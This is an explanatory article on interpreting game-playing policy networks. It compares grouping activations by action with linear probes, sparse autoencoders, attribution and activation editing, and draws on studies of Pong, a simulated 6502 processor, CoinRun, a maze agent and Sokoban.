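| Ball | Opponent's paddle | Activation vector | Nearest cluster | "Up" score minus "down" score | Action |
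|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | (10, 6) | Up | +2 | Up |
| High | Low | (10, 2) | Up | −2 | Down |
| Low | High | (2, 6) | Down | +2 | Up |
| Low | Low | (2, 2) | Down | −2 | Down |

Ordinary play contains only the first and last rows, where the ball, the opponent's paddle, the cluster and the action all agree. In the middle rows, the cluster follows the ball, but the action follows the paddle. Moving the ball alone shifts the activation vector by 8 but doesn't change the score difference, while moving the paddle alone shifts the vector by 4 and the score difference by 4. The clusters accurately show that the network encodes the ball, even though the ball has no influence on the action.

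A second network could have the same hidden layer but calculate the score difference as half of unit 1's output minus 3. In ordinary play it would also get +2 and −2, so its recording, clusters and actions would be identical to the first network's. In the middle rows it would choose the opposite actions, because it relies on the ball.

The clusters follow the ball in this example only because unit 1 varies more than unit 2. As in the earlier four-unit example, rescaling a unit can change the clusters without changing the play. Tripling unit 2's outputs and dividing its outgoing weights by three would make the clusters follow the paddle instead. The evidence about which cue the agent relies on is therefore changes in the action scores, since changes in the cluster are only evidence about what the clusters track.

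A trained network can show the same mismatch between activity and influence. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes a network trained to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The unit with the largest outgoing weight fluctuated only faintly, but its contribution to the output varied a lot. The reverse was true of the unit with the smallest weight.

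The test would be easy to run on a network like Phon-Amnuaisuk's. The opponent's paddle stays in a few columns near the left edge of the grid, so a program can take two recorded difference frames, one with both cues high and one with both low, and swap those columns. The ball must be outside those columns, and the agent's own paddle should look the same in both frames. The opponent's paddle must also be moving, or it won't appear in the difference frame. The lazy opponent would therefore disappear from the network's input whenever it stopped moving, so a bad score could come from either its unusual position or its absence from the input.

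The researcher should repeat the four-frame test over many recorded positions and average the effects, since a network might use the ball when the ball is close and the opponent's paddle when the ball is far away. Varying the distance between the ball and the opponent's paddle also helps. If the action scores change steadily as the paddle moves away from the ball, reliance on the paddle is a good explanation. If they change erratically, and only at distances that never occurred in training, the unfamiliar input is a more likely cause.

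A cluster number means little when a new vector lies much further from every centroid than the recorded vectors do. In the example, every recorded vector lies exactly on a centroid, but the vectors in the two middle rows are 4 away from the nearest centroid.

### Trying the methods on a processor

The opponent's paddle misled researchers partly because nobody knew the right answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by testing neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the type of processor in the Atari console, and recorded all 3,510 of its transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They didn't play the games because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick hardware.

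Jonas and Kording first damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damaging any one of another 186 stopped only one game. These 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one of the games needed during start-up. Jonas and Kording therefore describe it as grossly misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

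Jonas and Kording's tuning curves were misleading in the same way as the correlated cues in Pong. The curves showed how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, but the five shown in the paper have no direct connection with brightness. Jonas and Kording think the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game, which affected both the transistors and the screen.

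Other methods detected real features of the processor. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some closely matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Another analysis tested whether past activity in one region predicts activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, influence the accumulator, where results collect, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. None of the methods revealed the overall organisation that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic.

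Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and they expect that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Their conclusion is more careful than that of The Economist's cover, which called the toolkit of neuroscience "faulty", according to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017).

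Policy networks are easier to study than the processor in two ways. The processor runs any program, and the differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the games' code, so there was little reason to expect a transistor devoted to either game. A Pong network's policy is in its own weights, so a unit could be devoted to one job. A researcher can also isolate a single decision by feeding the network any chosen frame, which Jonas and Kording couldn't do with their games. The warning about tuning curves still applies fully, because a unit's activity can follow a game variable that the unit does not calculate and the policy does not use.

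Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, replied that much of the problem came from damaging one part at a time. They studied a small network that played Space Invaders poorly, averaging 337 points, against 148 for random play and about 1,650 for people. Removing neuron 0 hardly changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. They then removed many random combinations of neurons, measured how much difference each neuron made to each combination, and averaged the results. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

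Their method gives a better ranking of which parts matter, but it doesn't explain what those parts do. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which also builds on the processor study, argues that an explanation must preserve both a system's outputs and how it calculates them. For example, if two Pong agents follow different cues but act identically in ordinary play, an explanation based on one cue would predict both agents' actions but be wrong about how one of them chooses those actions.

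Researchers could similarly test within-action clustering on agents whose cues they already know. The readable agents would suit this test because each starts as a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, which a decision tree then copies. Only one version receives the opponent's position, so the other can't rely on it. If clusters from ordinary play looked like "ball high" and "ball low" in both versions, that would confirm that such clusters can't identify the cue. Clusters from frames where researchers move the ball and the opponent's paddle separately might distinguish the two versions.

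## What do other methods find that grouping by action misses?

Grouping steps by action and running k-means labels each step with an action and a cluster number. An activation vector of 200 numbers can hold much more, such as facts that vary too little to shape the clusters, or a plan for moves many steps away. Other methods can recover some of this information, and some also test whether the network uses it.

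### Linear probes

A *linear probe* predicts a chosen quantity from the activation vector h of a frozen network:

prediction = p·h + c

The researcher labels each recorded step with the quantity to be predicted, such as the ball's height, fits the weights p and the constant c on some matches, and measures the accuracy on others. Anand and colleagues used probes of this kind when they trained linear classifiers to predict game variables from the activations of an untrained network. The weights p also define a direction in activation space, because moving h along p raises the prediction.

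Suppose that, among the "up" steps, unit 1 outputs 0 or 10 depending on whether the ball is approaching, and unit 2 outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether the ball is about to bounce off a wall. With k = 2, k-means splits the steps by unit 1 alone. A probe with all its weight on unit 2 predicts the bounce perfectly. Probes can find small variations like this one, but only if the researcher thought to look for the quantity and has labels for it.

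A probe can also succeed too easily. In 200 dimensions, a linear classifier can divide almost any 201 points in any way at all, so perfect accuracy on 201 steps means nothing. Testing on new matches removes most of this problem, but a flexible probe might still work out the quantity itself from raw material in the layer. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this, the *control task*, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives the inputs random labels, which the network can't have learned, and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting score:

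selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, and is unrelated to the action selectivity of a unit. If a probe reads the ball's direction with 95% accuracy and learns random labels with 60%, its selectivity is 35 points. If it learns the random labels with 93% accuracy, the 95% is weak evidence that the layer encodes the ball's direction. For Pong, the researcher could divide the screen into small cells and give each cell a random label, so that the same labels apply in new matches.

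Probes don't solve the problem of correlated cues, because in ordinary Pong the probes for the ball's height and the opponent's height would have nearly the same weights.

### Looking for value in a Pong agent

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for representations of value in agents that play two-player Pong. They trained the agents with PPO, at first against themselves and later against earlier versions too. They mostly studied one agent whose actor and critic are separate convolutional networks. The critic has to output a value, but the actor could play without representing one.

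They trained some probes on labels taken from the critic's output for each frame, and others without labels, using only the symmetry of the game. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one is worth −0.6 to the other. They recorded every position from both players' points of view and trained the probe to give outputs for the two views that sum to zero, with an extra loss term to stop it from outputting zero everywhere.

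In the critic's last layer, the probe without labels found a direction that behaved like value. In the actor, only the probe with labels found one. The probe without labels instead found which side of the screen the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both of these facts reverse when the players swap places, so they satisfy the symmetry condition just as value does, and they were more prominent in the activations than value was.

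k-means works without such labels too, so clusters of "up" steps from this actor would probably reflect the ball's side and direction, and a difference in value could go unnoticed.

The evidence is preliminary, because Dumas and colleagues judged the probes from visualisations and did not calculate their accuracy. The critic was also a poor source of labels. Its value stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent, so a probe could match it fairly well just by detecting a missed ball.

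### What actors and critics keep

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference between the two networks more systematically. They trained agents on the 16 Procgen games, some with one shared representation for actor and critic and some with separate ones. They then estimated the mutual information between the activations and four quantities. These are the changes for PPO when the representations are separate instead of shared:

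| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Value, the later rewards in the episode | +37% | +41% |
| Which action came between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two steps are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic are separate networks, the actor keeps more information about actions and almost nothing that links one step to the next, while the critic does the reverse. Clusters in a layer they share will therefore reflect a mixture of both kinds of information.

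Garcin and colleagues illustrate the ideal actor with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The most compact representation that allows perfect decisions has two points, one for "accept" and one for "reject". This is the same merging of activations as in action collapse. The critic's ideal representation has one point for each possible value, which isn't enough to choose the right action, so an agent that had only those points would do best to reject every part.

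Real actors don't reach this ideal, as the 37% rise in value information shows. Garcin and colleagues attribute the rise to the training data, because a separate critic changes how the agent plays during training and leads it to observations that reveal more about value. The fraction of this information that the actor extracts barely changes. A cluster that matches value may therefore reflect the frames the agent saw, which is another reason to run the same analysis on the input.

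### Attribution in CoinRun

*Attribution* estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered an output. It becomes easier to read when combined with *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few shared directions d with strengths z that are never negative:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

k-means uses the same formula with a much stricter rule, that exactly one z is 1 and the rest are 0. The difference matters when two things happen together. In the earlier four-unit example, the two centroids were (4.5, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 4.5, 0, 0). A new step at (5, 5, 0, 0) is equally far from both, so its cluster is arbitrary. Factorisation can describe it as both patterns at once.

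Researchers applied this combination to a convolutional network that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin in a new level each time. In the third of five convolutional layers, they found directions for coins, saws, enemies and other objects, and attribution showed how each object affected the predicted chance of success. In one failed level, a passing enemy hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air, and the saw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another level, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. Grouping those steps by action would have shown only which way the agent was moving.

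The researchers then tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights to make it blind to one kind of object. After they removed the response to saws, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies hardly changed. Removing the response to enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Each figure comes from 10,000 levels. The edited network must still have had some other way to detect saws, because the original network lost 32.2% of levels to them when the researchers made saws invisible in the game itself.

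They also trained networks on different numbers of levels and judged how many features they could interpret. Averaged over two networks and two judges, the share of interpretable features was 20% with 100 training levels, fell to about 13% with 300, and reached 84% with 100,000. They suggest that varied training makes features readable because a network that can memorise its levels does not need general features. They call this highly unproven, since the ratings were subjective and the judges could partly guess which network they were rating. If it is right, Pong is not well suited to finding readable features, because every match takes place on the same screen with the same three objects.

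### Sparse autoencoders

A layer may hold more features than it has units. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes how, as a result, each unit in a robot policy mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's action, spreads over several units. This is called *superposition*, and it works best when most features are absent most of the time, so they rarely interfere with each other.

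Even without superposition, several facts can be true at once, but k-means gives each activation only one label. Ten independent yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, so k-means would need 1,024 clusters to separate them all.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that gives each fact a number of its own. It turns the activation vector into a longer list z, which is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

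z = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣz. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises activity, so few features are active at any step. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.

The penalty on total activity sometimes leads the autoencoder to use the wrong features. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (3, 4) could come from the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone at strength 5. Both options reproduce the vector exactly, but the total activity is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature even if the network combined two facts.

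DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the last hidden layer of a deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pacman. The layer has 512 units, and the autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which 50 can be active at a time. One feature is active in about 1% of frames, when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. It raises the scores for moving up or continuing and lowers the score for turning back. At the last hidden layer, a feature with strength z and direction d adds z(w·d) to the score of an action with outgoing weights w, so its effect is easy to calculate. A cluster number can't be divided into contributions to each action's score in this way.

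Another feature is active when the player is losing the last life. The game ignores the joystick at that point, so the feature can't help the agent. DuPlessie takes it as evidence that the network learned the concept. But the frames of the death animation look different from all others, and a network with random weights might separate them too.

About 80% of the features never became active in 1,000 games. Since 50 features are active at each frame, the remaining 400 or so are each active in about 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features active in more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, so the two described in detail are probably easier to interpret than most.

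Grouping by action doesn't separate guesses from informed choices. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a network that sorts nine objects into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules. It can tell which rule applies only from whether its moves are accepted or rejected. In one episode it tried a triangle in bucket 2, and the features for "triangle" and "bucket 2" were active together. After that move was rejected, it tried bucket 3, and "triangle" was active with "bucket 3". Another feature was most active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeded about half the time. Later in an episode, the same move can be an informed choice, but it would have the same action label.

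Tan and colleagues report that whenever the agent chose any bucket, at least one feature matching that bucket was active. But when any feature in a bucket's set was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time on average. The perfect recall is also less impressive because they trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's action scores, which was bound to preserve information about the chosen bucket.

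In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether the usual scores show that the features an autoencoder finds are real. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied realistically. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of these features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance. The type that DuPlessie used, which allows a fixed number of active features, recovered 43%.

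Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders on language models with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. On how well short descriptions predicted the features' activity, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On making precise edits, they scored 0.73 and 0.72. The restriction was loose, however, because each direction could turn by up to 37°, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point. With fully random directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the scores and not of the method. Neither DuPlessie nor Tan and colleagues report a comparison with random features, so it is unclear how much of what they found depends on training the autoencoder.

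### Redirecting a maze agent

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by editing them while the agent acts. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* with an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. A step to the right can serve either goal, so the "right" group contains activations from both cases.

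A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese. They replaced the activations of all 11 with activations from a different maze and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

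A much smaller edit, setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 in channel 55, also often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured control by the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the target. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path exactly only 1.3% of the time, so the edit strongly influences the agent but doesn't fully control it. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which means other parts of the network also track its location.

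### Plans in Sokoban

A plan concerns future actions, so the current action is weak evidence of what the plan is. Two agents may both push a box up, one to push it left afterwards and the other to push it right. Grouping by action puts these steps in the same group. It also splits a single plan across several groups as the agent carries it out.

The best evidence of plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them back. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The researchers labelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never", and used a similar label for the agent's next arrival on the square.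 They could assign these labels only after the episode ended.

Linear probes on the memory of a single square predicted both labels far better than probes on the raw board. This comparison is essential because, in a deterministic game, the board alone could reveal much of what the agent will do. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start, the predictions improved, as expected if the network was still working on its plan.

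To test whether the plan guides behaviour, Bush and colleagues added the probes' weights to the memory. They used levels with a short and a long route, and the edits discouraged the short one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on difficult levels, in which they tried to change individual moves. They used the smallest edit that raises a probe's output to a chosen level α:

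h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Their probe for box directions predicted moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then showed that probes are hardly needed for the same network, because individual channels already hold the planned moves. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. The three studies report these success rates for their edits:

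| Study | What the edit changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Agent's route, last layer | 98.8% (random direction: 27.8%) |
| Bush and colleagues | Box's route, last layer | 80.6% (random direction: 4.1%) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction of a box | 49.3% on average, 82.5% for the best of three directions |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction of the agent | 7.1% on average, 20.7% for the best of three directions |
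| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Box channels | 86.3% for any other direction |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Agent channels | 53.2% for any other direction |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Channels for the next action | 99.7% for any other direction |

The results for the agent's direction seem to conflict, with 98.8% in one study and 7.1% in another. The likely explanation, from the 2025 study, is that the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had to walk some distance before it reached the boxes, so only its own route mattered. On the difficult levels, many of the edited moves were pushes, which the box plan controls.

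The 7.1% also shows that information can be easy to read from a network with a probe and still have little influence on the next move. The probe for the agent's direction predicted well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 72 out of 100. Another probe, for which box the agent would move next, scored 74, but edits based on it succeeded only 5.5% of the time.

The 99.7% for the next-action channels is the highest figure in the table, but it is one of the least informative because those channels come just before the output. Editing the action scores themselves would work every time and reveal nothing. The box channels matter more because they affect moves that are still far off. Another test involved the 59 path channels, which hold planned paths. Erasing what they had stored from earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the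 other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Some channels also separate plans for different times. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later move until the earlier one is done. A cluster number, or a state in one of Koul and colleagues' finite-state machines, could at best identify the whole combination of plans, without showing which part belongs to which box.

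In the 2024 study, sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. The best autoencoder feature for the action "up" had an F1 score of 84, while a single channel and a linear probe both scored 92.

### Labels, cost and cause

The methods differ most in what the researcher has to supply and in whether they change anything inside the network:

| Method | Labels needed | Main cost | Kind of evidence |
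|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping by action, then k-means | Recorded actions | Naming and checking the clusters | Correlation |
| Linear probe | The chosen quantity at every step | Obtaining the labels | Correlation |
| Attribution with factorisation | None, but someone has to name the features | Inspecting many frames | Estimated influence on an output |
| Sparse autoencoder | None, but someone has to name the features | Training and checking a second network | Correlation, unless the researcher edits the features |
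| Editing activations | A channel or direction to edit, usually from another method | Running the network again for each edit | Cause, in the situations tested |

The computation these methods need depends heavily on the network. A probe for one Sokoban square has 160 weights, while Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a data-centre chip to train each autoencoder for a language model.
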